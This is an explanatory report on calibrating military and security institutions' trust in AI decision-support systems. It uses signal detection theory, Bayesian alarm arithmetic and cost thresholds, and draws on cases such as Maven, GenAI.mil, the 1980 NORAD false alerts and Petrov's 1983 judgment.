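# Calibrating defence institutions' trust in AI to what it can do

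## What calibrated trust means and where defence institutions use AI

Armed forces and security agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, warn of attack, analyse intelligence and draft plans. In most of these jobs the AI is a decision-support system, meaning software that offers information or recommendations which a human may accept or reject. The result therefore depends on both the quality of the output and how people use it. Calibrated trust matches a system's measured performance on a given task under given conditions. An institution that trusts a system too much acts on its mistakes, while one that trusts it too little ignores correct warnings and passes up real improvements.

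### Trust, reliance and performance

Trust is a belief about how well a system will perform a given task. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes it as an attitude with emotional as well as rational sources. Reliance is how people act on the system's output, whether they accept it, check it or reject it. Performance is how well the system actually does the task. For a system that looks for something, performance depends largely on how often it produces false alarms (reports of something that is not there) and misses (failures to report something that is there).

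Suppose an analyst uses software that marks military trucks in drone footage. She trusts it because nineteen of every twenty marks were correct in tests. When it marks a truck beside a clinic, she asks for a second pass by the drone, because a wrong strike would kill patients and nobody has to decide for another hour. She is right not to rely on the software here, even though she trusts it. That night, a different program warns of incoming rockets. She distrusts this program because most of its alarms have been false, but she runs to the shelter anyway, since she has only fifteen seconds, cannot check the warning, and would lose little if it were wrong.

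Reliance therefore depends on the consequences of a mistake, the time left and the other evidence available, as well as on trust. This makes trust hard to measure. Konaev and colleagues list the usual methods as questionnaires, recordings of brain activity, and observation of whether people take a system's advice. Observation measures reliance rather than trust, and someone who watched the analyst run for the shelter would draw the wrong conclusion about her beliefs.

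### Errors of belief and errors of conduct

Over-trust is trust above what measured performance warrants, and under-trust is trust below it. If tests show that 80 of every 100 marks the software makes are correct, an operator who expects 95 to be correct over-trusts it, and one who expects 60 under-trusts it.

Automation bias is the tendency to act on a machine's wrong output, or to fail to act on something the machine has not flagged. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), another CSET brief, separates these two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows an incorrect output, for instance by approving a strike on a farm tractor that the software has labelled a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came, for instance when an analyst scrolls past a launcher that is visible on the screen but unmarked.

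Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is the better guide. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) explains that it is not simply the opposite of automation bias. A person who relies heavily on a tool cannot also be averse to it, but a person without automation bias may just be using the tool as its makers intended. Aversion can do as much damage as automation bias, but the paper notes that work on military AI focuses more on the latter. One reason is that current AI errors tend to be plausible falsehoods rather than obvious breakdowns. Another is that people blame a harmful action more than a harmful failure to act, even when the outcome is the same.

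A bad outcome alone does not show bias of either kind. If software is right 95 times in 100 and its user has no other information, accepting every output is the best policy, but it will still produce five errors in every hundred cases. Users show signs of automation bias when they set aside contrary evidence or stop making checks they have time for.

### Where the research came from

Most of this vocabulary is older than modern AI and comes from the study of cockpits, control rooms and factories. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined misuse as relying on automation too much and disuse as neglecting it, as when operators switch off an alarm that has sounded falsely too often. They used abuse to mean managers and designers automating a job without considering how this affects the people who must supervise it.

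*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) compared volunteers doing a simulated flight task with a highly but not perfectly reliable automated aid to others who had only their instruments. The volunteers without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events when it failed to prompt them, and followed its wrong directives even when these contradicted their training and instruments they knew to be accurate. The finding matters for defence because it shows that even a highly reliable aid can make a human and machine together worse at part of a job than the human alone.

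*Trust in Automation*, by John Lee and Katrina See (2004), then gave the field its present aim by arguing that designers should seek appropriate trust rather than more trust, which had often been their goal. It also held that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. It is less certain how far this research applies to current systems. Konaev and colleagues observed in 2021 that most studies concerned conventional automation or older expert systems, and that notably less work had been done on AI. An autopilot usually has a short list of known failure modes, whereas a chatbot can answer one question well and a nearly identical one badly, in equally fluent prose.

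### Trust in what, exactly

A belief about AI can be tested, and so calibrated, only if it is about a specific task, version of a system and set of conditions. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 percent of respondents in China and 25 percent in the United States said they trusted AI. No test could show either group to be right, because their answers were about AI in general.

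How much trust is appropriate depends on the task, even within one machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 fighters launching by catapult from US Navy aircraft carriers. Pilots keep their hands off the control stick during the launch because the flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The flight manual tells them to stay out of the loop but still monitor the launch closely. High trust in the flight computer is correct for those few seconds, but it gives pilots no reason to trust other software on the same aircraft to pick a target.

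Trust should vary with conditions because an average can hide differences in accuracy between them. If software is right 95 percent of the time over open desert and 65 percent of the time over cities, and half its images come from each, its overall accuracy is 80 percent. An operator who expects 80 percent everywhere is calibrated on average but over-trusts the software by 15 points over cities, where mistakes are most likely to kill civilians. Lee and See used the word "resolution" for how finely trust follows such differences. The self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 is a civilian example. According to Konaev and colleagues, investigators found that its software recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulation but coped poorly with people who behaved unexpectedly, for example by crossing outside a marked crossing.

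Versions matter because a supplier can replace the model behind a program without changing what the user sees on screen. Beliefs about AI also become outdated as systems improve. In 2021, Konaev and colleagues judged machine-learning systems, which learn patterns from data, largely unready for operational use beyond certain information-processing functions. An officer who formed a view of AI from that generation of software and kept it would be judging current systems by what older ones could do.

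People do not naturally keep these distinctions. Kahn and colleagues report in the CSET brief that drivers who first encountered a more capable automated car tended to trust other, possibly less capable ones just as much. Defence staff could do the same, since many now use several AI systems in one working day.

### What the systems do in late 2026

Most of the published figures concern the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Its best-known system for finding targets is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. Maven uses computer vision to recognise objects in images and combines the results with other sensor data and intelligence, so that staff can identify targets and present them to a commander. Kahn and colleagues report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that, before 2026, twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match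 the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Use has since grown fast. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number of Maven users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Between those dates the United States went to war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, and spoke of "magic on the battlefield". Both men were promoting the system at a conference, and their figures show scale but not how many of the targets struck had been correctly identified by the software and its users.

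Maven is also becoming more than a targeting tool. A March 2026 memo directed military leaders to make it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget, and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). It now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), and Stanley told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. This makes calibration harder. A logistics officer and a targeting officer who both say they trust Maven may mean functions with quite different error rates, and staff who no longer have the older systems can't compare Maven with them.

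Other armed forces have similar systems. Israel has used two, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza to recommend targets and to search large databases of suspected combatants. Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva gather battlefield sensor data for users to query, and also offer recommendations. These tools blur the line between targeting and intelligence analysis, where AI sorts reports and images, looks for patterns and flags a few items out of thousands for an analyst. In this work, misses are harder to notice than false alarms because analysts seldom go back to the items the software ranked low.

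Governments disclose much less about early warning, the detection of missile launches and other attacks through satellites and radar. Kahn and colleagues include nuclear command and control among the areas for which militaries are developing or fielding AI, but outsiders cannot tell how much of any national warning system depends on machine learning. Early warning has the least room for error, because a false alarm could start a war and a missed attack could leave a country minutes late in responding.

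In planning, decision-support systems propose courses of action, route forces, allocate supplies and help decide who receives medical care first. A plan can rarely be marked right or wrong, as the identification of a truck can. To measure a system's performance, an institution has to compare its plan with one a competent staff would have produced from the same information, and few commanders have enough staff to produce both.

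Far more people use general chatbots. The Pentagon launched its own platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and has since added versions of ChatGPT and Grok. The ChatGPT version is intended for document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to an official news article (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). The War Department reported more than one million unique users in February 2026 (*GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*), and by June it put the number of personnel who had used the platform at over 1.6 million. In September Mazol put the number at 1.7 million out of 3 million, with about half a million using it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

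A larger figure appeared that same week in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), which attributed it to a top defence official. The number of people who used the platform in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used it, so the two officials were counting different things unless many new users joined within days. The figure of 1.7 million is safer because it fits the earlier official counts. Mazol also announced that the department would extend such models to its secret and top-secret networks. Staff who learned to trust a chatbot for editing memos will then use it for work where a wrong answer does much more harm.

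### Operators, commanders and institutions

Three parties place trust in a military AI system, and they see different evidence. The operator sees its outputs one at a time. With long use, an operator can learn where the software goes wrong, such as on vehicles under trees or reports in a certain dialect. But one operator's experience is a small sample, and a run of good weeks can easily lead them to trust the system more than its full record would support.

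The commander usually sees an AI system's output after others have handled it, as a marked point on a map, a list of targets or a paragraph in a briefing, and it may no longer include the operator's doubts. Commanders also decide how much certainty to demand. Many systems attach a confidence score to an output, which is the system's estimate of the probability that the output is correct, and someone has to choose the score at which people act. Early press accounts of Lavender described operators with only seconds to approve each strike. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on later reporting, think that this was probably incorrect and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted. If so, much of the trust in Lavender depended on a threshold chosen before any operator looked at a name.

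The institution buys the system, writes the rules and decides on training, often through officials who never work with the system's output. One error it can make is premature fielding, which means putting a system into use before it performs as its users believe it does. Another is a missed advance, a real improvement in its own or a rival's AI that it fails to recognise or use. It can guard against both through operational testing, in which typical users, rather than the maker, try the system in realistic conditions outside the laboratory.

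Institutions can keep over-trusting a system despite a great deal of contrary evidence from people lower down. Kahn and colleagues recall in the CSET brief that faults in the UK Post Office's accounting software, which was not AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Those in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the software was faulty. Kahn warns that requiring a human to approve each decision can create a false sense of security. If the institution has taught its people that the machine is right, the person who approves will probably believe so too.

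Leaders can also change what an institution believes about AI without new evidence of how well it performs. When GenAI.mil opened, Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to work with AI daily and called it "your teammate". In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the change marks no technical milestone, and that researchers normally reserve the word "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass human intelligence. Nobody has measured how the new name affects users' expectations, but if it has any effect, it presumably raises them.

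### Why defence makes calibration hard

People who work with military AI rarely learn whether it was right as promptly or clearly as a weather forecaster, who knows the next morning whether it rained. The events that matter most to them also hardly ever happen, and an early-warning crew may serve for years without a real attack. With so few events, even a perfect record is weak evidence. A system that misses one attack in four would still catch ten out of ten about 6 times in 100, so catching all ten is not enough to firmly rule out a miss rate that high. When the thing a detector looks for is rare (a low base rate), even an accurate detector also produces many false alarms for each correct one.

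Often nobody learns the outcome. After a strike on a building in hostile territory, the attacker may have only an image of rubble. Targets that the software misses are even harder to count, because nobody investigates a truck it did not mark. An operator who learns from this uneven feedback may become well calibrated about false alarms while knowing almost nothing about misses.

Even when someone knows the outcome, secrecy may keep it from the people who need it. The operator may lack clearance for the damage assessment, and outside researchers see neither the tests nor the results. It can even be hard to find out who is responsible. Vincent reports that in November 2026 Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm who was directing the Maven program, and that the list of leaders on the office's website had been cut to two names. An operator who wants to report a pattern of errors, or a member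 of Congress who wants to see the error rate, needs to know who is in charge.

Finally, opponents try to make the software fail. They can use camouflage and decoys, corrupt a model's training data, or alter an object too slightly for a person to notice. Konaev and colleagues mention a demonstration in which such alterations led an image classifier to label a turtle as a gun. An ordinary test predicts later performance only if future cases resemble past ones, but an enemy who finds a weakness will exploit it as often as possible. A system that scored 95 percent last year may do far worse against an opponent who has studied it, and users who still expect 95 percent will then trust it too much.

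## Working out what false alarms and misses cost

Before an institution tests a system, it has to decide how good the system needs to be, which depends on how much harm its errors would do. The institution needs to put a number on how bad each false alarm and each miss would be, and estimate how often the threat really occurs. It can then work out how likely a threat must be before anyone acts on it, and how much of that certainty a machine can provide. Most of the arithmetic comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals in the 1950s.

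### Hit rates, false-alarm rates and thresholds

The theory starts from the fact that evidence is usually ambiguous. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with a simplified example of testing for glaucoma, an eye disease. Pressure runs from 0 to 40 units in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased eyes, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. The doctor has to choose a threshold, say 30, and treat every eye at or above it as diseased. Some healthy eyes will then test positive and some diseased ones negative, however carefully the doctor reads the gauge.

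A detector's hit rate is the share of real cases that it reports, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it reports as real. Lowering the threshold for reporting a case raises both. In an example from Swets and colleagues, radiologists screening for breast cancer who order further tests whenever they put the probability of cancer above 5 percent might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. With a threshold of 2 percent, they might catch 95 and alarm 50. The extra hits come entirely from the lower threshold, since the radiologists are no better at telling a tumour from healthy tissue.

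A better detector can both raise the hit rate and lower the false-alarm rate. In an experiment that Swets and colleagues describe, six general radiologists read 118 mammograms unaided. Months later they read them again with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, their hit rate rose from 67 to 80 percent. A stricter threshold would have kept the hit rate at 67 percent and cut the false-alarm rate to 8 percent, and a threshold in between would have improved both. A buyer who hears that a new system catches more targets should ask whether its false-alarm rate also rose, because a supplier can raise any detector's hit rate just by lowering the threshold.

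Missile warning involves the same trade-off. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, reported to the US Senate that natural phenomena could look like missile launches to infrared satellites. The system had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch without overwhelming its crews with false alarms, a balance the two senators called "a continuing problem". Duty officers held 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate detections that might threaten North America, and 69 more in the first half of 1980, an average of about one every four days over the eighteen months. None of the detections was an attack. A system that never raised an alarm would have been right throughout, so a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of a warning system.

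### Why most alarms can be false

The hit rate is the probability of an alarm given an attack. A commander looking at an alarm needs the reverse, the probability of an attack given the alarm. Bayes' rule converts one into the other with the help of the base rate:

P(attack given alarm) = (base rate × hit rate) / [(base rate × hit rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

Take an invented warning system that detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the days without one. Suppose that the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 on any given day. The rule gives

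(0.00001 × 0.99) / [(0.00001 × 0.99) + (0.99999 × 0.001)] ≈ 0.0098

so an alarm is right about 1 percent of the time. Counting days makes this easier to see. In 100,000 days, or about 274 years, there is one attack to expect, and the system will almost certainly detect it. The other 99,999 days produce about 100 false alarms. A perfect hit rate would hardly change the result, but cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would raise the share of correct alarms to about 9 percent.

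The base rate is the least certain of these numbers. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that probabilities in this field may be "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them. If the chance of attack were 1 in 10,000 a day, the same alarm would be right 9 percent of the time, and if it were 1 in a million, 0.1 percent. The chance goes up in a crisis, and at 1 in 1,000 a day the alarm is as likely to be true as false. Analysts at the research organisation RAND observe that leaders in a crisis may be more willing to launch missiles when they see apparently credible signs of attack. Some of that willingness is justified, because an alarm is more likely to be true in a crisis. But frightened leaders may raise their estimate further than the facts allow, perhaps in a crisis that the other side has not noticed.

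Machine-learning software also learns how common attacks are in its training data, which can make its confidence scores misleading. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that AI for missile warning would have to learn from simulated data, since no large record of nuclear attacks exists. Its developers would then choose the base rate in that data. If they made half the examples attacks, a confidence score of 99 percent would be accurate only if half of all real cases were attacks. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a formula for converting such a score to a different base rate. If 1 in 100,000 cases were an attack, the 99 percent would become about 0.1 percent. The conversion assumes that real attacks and quiet days look like the ones in training, which nobody can check for attacks that have never happened.

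### What a second sensor adds

A second sensor of the same quality, with errors independent of the first's, would give a false alarm on only 1 in 1,000 of the days when the first gives one. Over 100,000 days, there would be an average of 0.1 false double alarms and 0.98 true ones, so a double alarm would be right about 91 percent of the time. But a commander who waits for both sensors would miss about 2 percent of attacks instead of 1 percent.

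The second sensor is just as useful when it shows nothing. If the first sensor gives an alarm but the second, which should also have detected an attack, does not, the probability of an attack falls from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

These gains shrink quickly if the sensors share a flaw. If 1 in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms also set off the second, a double alarm is right only about half the time. If 1 in 10 do, the figure is 9 percent. If all of them do, it is back to 1 percent, and the second sensor increases confidence without making an alarm any more likely to be right.

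The American missile warning system was well protected against flaws shared between its sensors. Its satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor and its radars tracked the missile itself, so the same thing was unlikely to fool both. But much of the data passed through the same equipment at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the secretary to the president, traced three false warnings between 28 May and 6 June of that year to a single component there. Hart and Goldwater explain that a faulty chip had put the digit 2, at random, into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Adding more sensors that fed the same equipment would not have helped. The command posts recognised the error partly because they also received some data straight from the sensors, and those displays showed no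 missiles.

Independence therefore has to hold at every step from the sensor to the screen. Two AI models trained on the same simulated attacks may make the same mistakes, even if one analyses satellite images and the other analyses radar. A single model that merges both kinds of data can remove that independence entirely, unless the original feeds stay visible.

### The rule for acting

An alarm with a 1 percent chance of being right may or may not be worth acting on. Let p be the probability that the threat is real. If a commander acts, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If the commander holds back, it is p × C(miss). Acting is the cheaper choice when

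p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a response is justified when the probability of a real threat is at least 50 percent. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent, so it can be right to act on a threat that probably does not exist. Elkan compares this to a bank refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In the worked example, responding to a single alarm is justified only if a miss would be at least 101 times as bad as a false alarm.

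The hard part is estimating the costs of the errors. Elkan's general version of the rule also includes the costs of correct decisions, so each term is a difference between two costs. C(false alarm) is how much worse it is to act than to hold back when there is no threat, and C(miss) is how much worse it is to hold back than to act when the threat is real. The cost of missing a nuclear attack is therefore only the part of the damage that a response would have prevented. If launching missiles would save no cities, the loss of the cities is not part of C(miss).

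Once people agree on how bad a false alarm and a miss are, the rule above gives the probability at which to act. To find the heat reading or confidence score that corresponds to this probability, a designer also needs the base rate, which is how common the threat is. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) stress this in a paper on how values should affect scientific judgments. A setting that suits a border in wartime will produce far too many alarms on the same border in peacetime.

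### Four kinds of alarm

Each response has its own threshold, so the same alarm can justify one response and rule out another. The ratio in brackets in this table is the cost of a false alarm to the cost of a miss. These ratios are invented, and another planner could reasonably choose different ones.

| Alarm | Less costly response | Act above | More costly response | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
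| Nuclear attack | Start bomber engines (1 to 999) | 0.1% | Launch missiles (999 to 1) | 99.9% |
| Incoming missile or aircraft | Fire where no friendly or civilian aircraft fly (1 to 49) | 2% | Fire where airliners fly (4 to 1) | 80% |
| Network intrusion | Have an analyst look for 20 minutes (1 to 199) | 0.5% | Disconnect a headquarters (1 to 1) | 50% |
| Intelligence lead | Send a drone for a second look (1 to 19) | 5% | Strike a building (19 to 1) | 95% |

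With these figures, the single nuclear alarm from the worked example justifies starting the engines, but even the double alarm does not justify launching. American practice in 1980 was similar. On 3 June, bomber crews started their engines because of the false warning and later shut them down. Hart and Goldwater called this prudent, because the aircraft would have had only minutes to escape a real attack. More serious steps required more senior people. Officers held the 147 conferences on possible threats but only four of the next kind, which brought in leaders such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had never held one of the final kind, which brings in the president.

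The ratio for launching missiles depends heavily on what would survive an attack. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) modelled four response policies, including launching only after impact and launching under attack, and treated the choice as depending partly on how reliable the warning is. A country with submarines that can retaliate later loses little by waiting, but a miss is much worse for a country that expects to lose its whole force in the first strike, so its threshold for launching is lower. Horowitz expects countries with such vulnerable forces to take the greatest risks with AI.

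In air defence, the consequences of an error can change within minutes. An interceptor fired at nothing over empty sea wastes money and ammunition, but a false alarm is far more serious once an airliner enters the area. A crew with seconds to decide cannot work this out, so someone has to set the thresholds beforehand for each kind of airspace and make sure that the software or the crew switches between them. A ship with a second layer of defence can also demand more certainty from the first, because a miss by the first layer does less harm if the second can still stop the threat.

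Each response to an alarm in cyber defence uses few resources, but there are a very large number of alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical small network that produces a million log records a day, including 20 from intruders. If a detector flagged every intruder record and only 1 in 100,000 harmless ones, about two thirds of its alarms would be correct. Cutting its hit rate to 70 percent would lower that share only to 58 percent, whereas raising its false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 instead would lower it to about 2 percent.

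According to the table, an alarm with a 2 percent chance of being real is still worth an analyst's time. But Axelsson expected the security officer to learn to ignore all the alarms, even with enough time to check them. Any estimate of the harm a false alarm does therefore has to include its effect on how people treat the next one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times as a middle course between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless.

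Staff and equipment usually limit how many intelligence leads a unit can check. A unit with ten drone flights a day cannot recheck two hundred leads, even if every one is above 5 percent. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) argues for judging software by the value of the decisions it leads to, and separates decisions that stand alone from those that compete for a limited resource. For the drone unit, the number of leads worth a flight among the software's ten highest-ranked matters much more than its hit rate across all two hundred.

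Passing on a warning takes few resources, so even a low probability of attack can justify it. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* applies this reasoning to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The probability of any particular attack was fairly low, but the consequences were serious enough that a warning could have been valuable. The article also finds that the Japanese fleet's radio silence was quite informative, but people at the time misread it. An AI system that flags only what it detects would miss this kind of clue.

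### The same errors in decisions about technology

An institution considering a new AI system faces the same choice as an officer looking at an alarm. It has imperfect evidence that the system performs well enough, and it can act on that evidence or hold back.

| Question | Acts, rightly | Acts, wrongly | Holds back, wrongly | Holds back, rightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this warning true? | Responds to a real threat | Responds to a false alarm | Misses a real threat | Dismisses a false alarm |
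| Is this system good enough? | Fields a system that works | Premature fielding | Missed advance | Keeps out a system that does not work |

An institution that trusts AI too much is more likely to field it too early, and one that trusts it too little is more likely to miss advances. Horowitz draws on research into business firms to describe the same trade-off, in which overconfidence makes a firm less likely to pass over a useful innovation but more likely to make a risky investment.

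Suppose that one in ten products offered to a defence ministry performs as promised, and that 90 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the others do well in the maker's demonstration. By Bayes' rule, a product that does well has only a 25 percent chance of being good. Suppose it then goes through an operational test that 90 percent of good products and 5 percent of the others pass, regardless of how they did in the demonstration. If it passes, its chance of being good rises to about 86 percent. If the maker wrote the test or chose the test cases, the two results share a flaw and the second is much weaker evidence.

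The action rule also applies here. A moderate chance that a chatbot will edit routine memos well is reason enough to try it, because the decision is easy to reverse. The same chance doesn't justify replacing the staff who check targets, because they move on and their skills fade, which makes the decision hard to reverse. A trial in one unit is like starting the engines, since it commits the institution to little and gives it time to find out more.

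How much an institution loses by missing an advance depends on the method it would otherwise use. In an interview for the Texas National Security Review, *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz complains that people too rarely ask "What was doing the job before, and how good was it?" A detector that makes many errors may still be an improvement if tired human watchkeepers make more. Anyone who compares the detector with a perfect human will underestimate the loss from rejecting it.

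Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, also says in the interview that the United States goes too slowly far more often than too fast. This is his judgment from experience, and he gives no count of either error. He also made it before much of the growth of 2026, including the doubling of Maven's users. A count would not settle the matter anyway, because one premature fielding of AI in missile warning could do more harm than a hundred missed advances in logistics.

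### How the two levels interact

An institution's opinion of its warning system affects how it reads each alarm. If leaders believe the system in the worked example gives a false alarm once in 100,000 days, when the true figure is once in 1,000, they will think an alarm is 50 percent likely to be real, when the correct figure is 1 percent. They will then wrongly take any action whose threshold lies between those two percentages, such as disconnecting networks or dispersing forces. This can happen even if the officer on duty is careful, because the mistake was already in the briefing. Horowitz adds that a country that trusted such a system completely might cut its watch officers, which would reduce the chance that someone would question a false warning, as a Soviet officer did in 1983.

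Under-trust can lead an institution to ignore a true warning or fail to recognise a false one. Suppose that the second sensor is as good as the first, but the institution believes that its false-alarm rate is 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. It will then judge a double alarm 9 percent likely to be real, when the correct figure is 91 percent, and may ignore a true warning. If it disregards the second sensor altogether, it cannot use an empty screen there to lower the probability that the first sensor's alarm is real from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. In June 1980, the direct displays could reassure the command posts only because officers believed them. Horowitz argues that AI that detects launches sooner could give leaders extra time to discover that a warning is false, but only if they trust the system enough to use it.

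One error can also lead to the other. Horowitz describes "adoption backsliding", in which early accidents turn a bureaucracy against a whole technology. An institution that fields a poor system too early may therefore reject a good one a few years later.

### Whether a little distrust is a useful hedge

If a false alarm could start a nuclear war, it may seem wise to trust the warning system slightly less than it deserves. Horowitz raises the possibility that "a small trust gap", in which people doubt an algorithm that is effective, could hedge against automation bias in detecting missile attacks. Horowitz mentions this in a single example and offers no experiment or case in support.

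The best argument for it is that there is little evidence behind the trust. In the worked example, a double alarm is 91 percent likely to be real if the sensors are independent. A planner who is 90 percent sure that they are, but sees a 10 percent chance that they share a flaw that makes every false alarm appear on both, should lower that figure to about 9 percent.

A well-calibrated person, however, would have this doubt whenever the measurements do not cover the conditions in question, so it is not under-trust. The horror of a mistaken launch does not call for extra distrust either, because the 99.9 percent threshold already reflects it. Lowering the probability as well would count the same danger twice. When the probabilities and costs are right, the action rule gives the lowest expected cost, and further distrust can only raise it.

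Deliberately trusting an AI system too little can help offset an opposite error. For example, crews under stress may follow the screen whatever their orders are, or leaders may have set the threshold too low. The right amount of distrust depends on the size of that error, which is hard to measure in people who have never faced an attack.

Distrust of a warning system fails as a hedge against war if leaders also doubt the system when it reports no attack. Suppose that in a severe crisis the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100, and the system shows nothing. Leaders who know that it catches 99 percent of attacks can lower their estimate to about 1 in 10,000. If they wrongly believe that it catches only half, they will lower it only to about 1 in 200, which is some fifty times too high. Their distrust then makes war more likely, because fear of a missed attack might push them to strike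 first.

Slight distrust also fails when it spreads to responses that are urgent and do little harm if the alarm is false. A crew that doubts every alarm may be slow to start the bombers' engines, even though delay could do far more harm than starting them needlessly. Slight distrust may also grow, because false alarms keep adding to it, while true alarms, which might restore trust, almost never occur. People can end up ignoring every alarm, as Axelsson's security officer does.

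It is safer to put the caution in the rule for acting. Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, had instructions to alert the force on any indication of attack. Hart and Goldwater report that after the false alerts, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors under most conditions before alerting the force. The new instruction made a false alert less likely without requiring anyone to trust the sensors less than their record justified.

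## Diagnosing past failures of trust

Strategic Air Command could improve its rule in 1980 because investigators had found the faulty chip and worked out how each command post responded to it. Public discussion of an accident is usually cruder and focuses on whether the human or the machine was to blame. An institution can't tell from that whether its people should trust the machine more or less, because they may have believed a faulty machine or ignored a sound one, or the machine may have accurately shown them an outdated record.

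### Five questions for reading an accident

Five questions help to tell these cases apart:

1. What did the system report?
2. Was it right?
3. What did people believe about it?
4. What could they have checked?
5. Which rule or habit shaped their choice?

Establishing what the system reported can be hard, because a warship or command post has many displays and two people in the same room may have looked at different ones. Recorded data are better evidence than memory, because witnesses under stress often recall what they expected to see.

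When an AI system's report is wrong, the remedy depends on the cause. The system may have produced a wrong output from sound data, or correctly processed wrong data, such as an old map. A human check may also have been missing, even though someone had the time and means to find the mistake. One accident can involve all three causes, and a more accurate model won't correct an old map or supply the missing check.

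People's beliefs about the system show whether they trusted it too much or too little. The checks available to them show whether they had a better option, since an operator with ten seconds and no other source of information may have had none. Rules and habits explain why several competent people made the same choice, and they are often the easiest part for an institution to change. Investigators should judge decisions by what people could have known at the time, because a bad decision can turn out well.

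The Soviet warning system of 1983, the Aegis system on USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries of 2003 followed rules that programmers had written and did not use machine learning. Their failures show how people under pressure treat a machine, but reveal much less about how machine-learning models fail.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The data came from Oko, a new network of Soviet satellites, and the computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating. Horowitz recounts that the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. The alert was false, and the usual explanation is that the system misidentified sunlight reflected off high clouds as burning rocket motors.

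Petrov explained his reasoning in later interviews, including one with the BBC in 2013. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles. He also thought the system was unfinished, and operators with another view of the launch area told him they saw no missiles. Any missiles would still have been beyond the range of ground radars. His instructions were to rely on the computer, so he disobeyed them when he rejected its warning.

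The small number of missiles was good evidence that the alarm was false. Suppose a fault would show a handful of launches half the time, but a real attack would start with so few only one time in a hundred. Seeing five would then divide the odds of an attack by fifty. The true figures were less clear, since Soviet leaders also feared a small surprise strike on their command posts. Petrov told the BBC that he had never been certain the alarm was false.

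The Petrov case can't by itself show that humans should be sceptical of machines, though people often cite it for this. One correct rejection doesn't show how many true warnings an equally sceptical officer would reject. Petrov's doubt was reasonable because he had evidence that did not come from the computer. An officer who simply disliked computers might have made the same call, and would have made it in a real attack too. The Soviet Union published no inquiry, so much of the story depends on what Petrov remembered years later.

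### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

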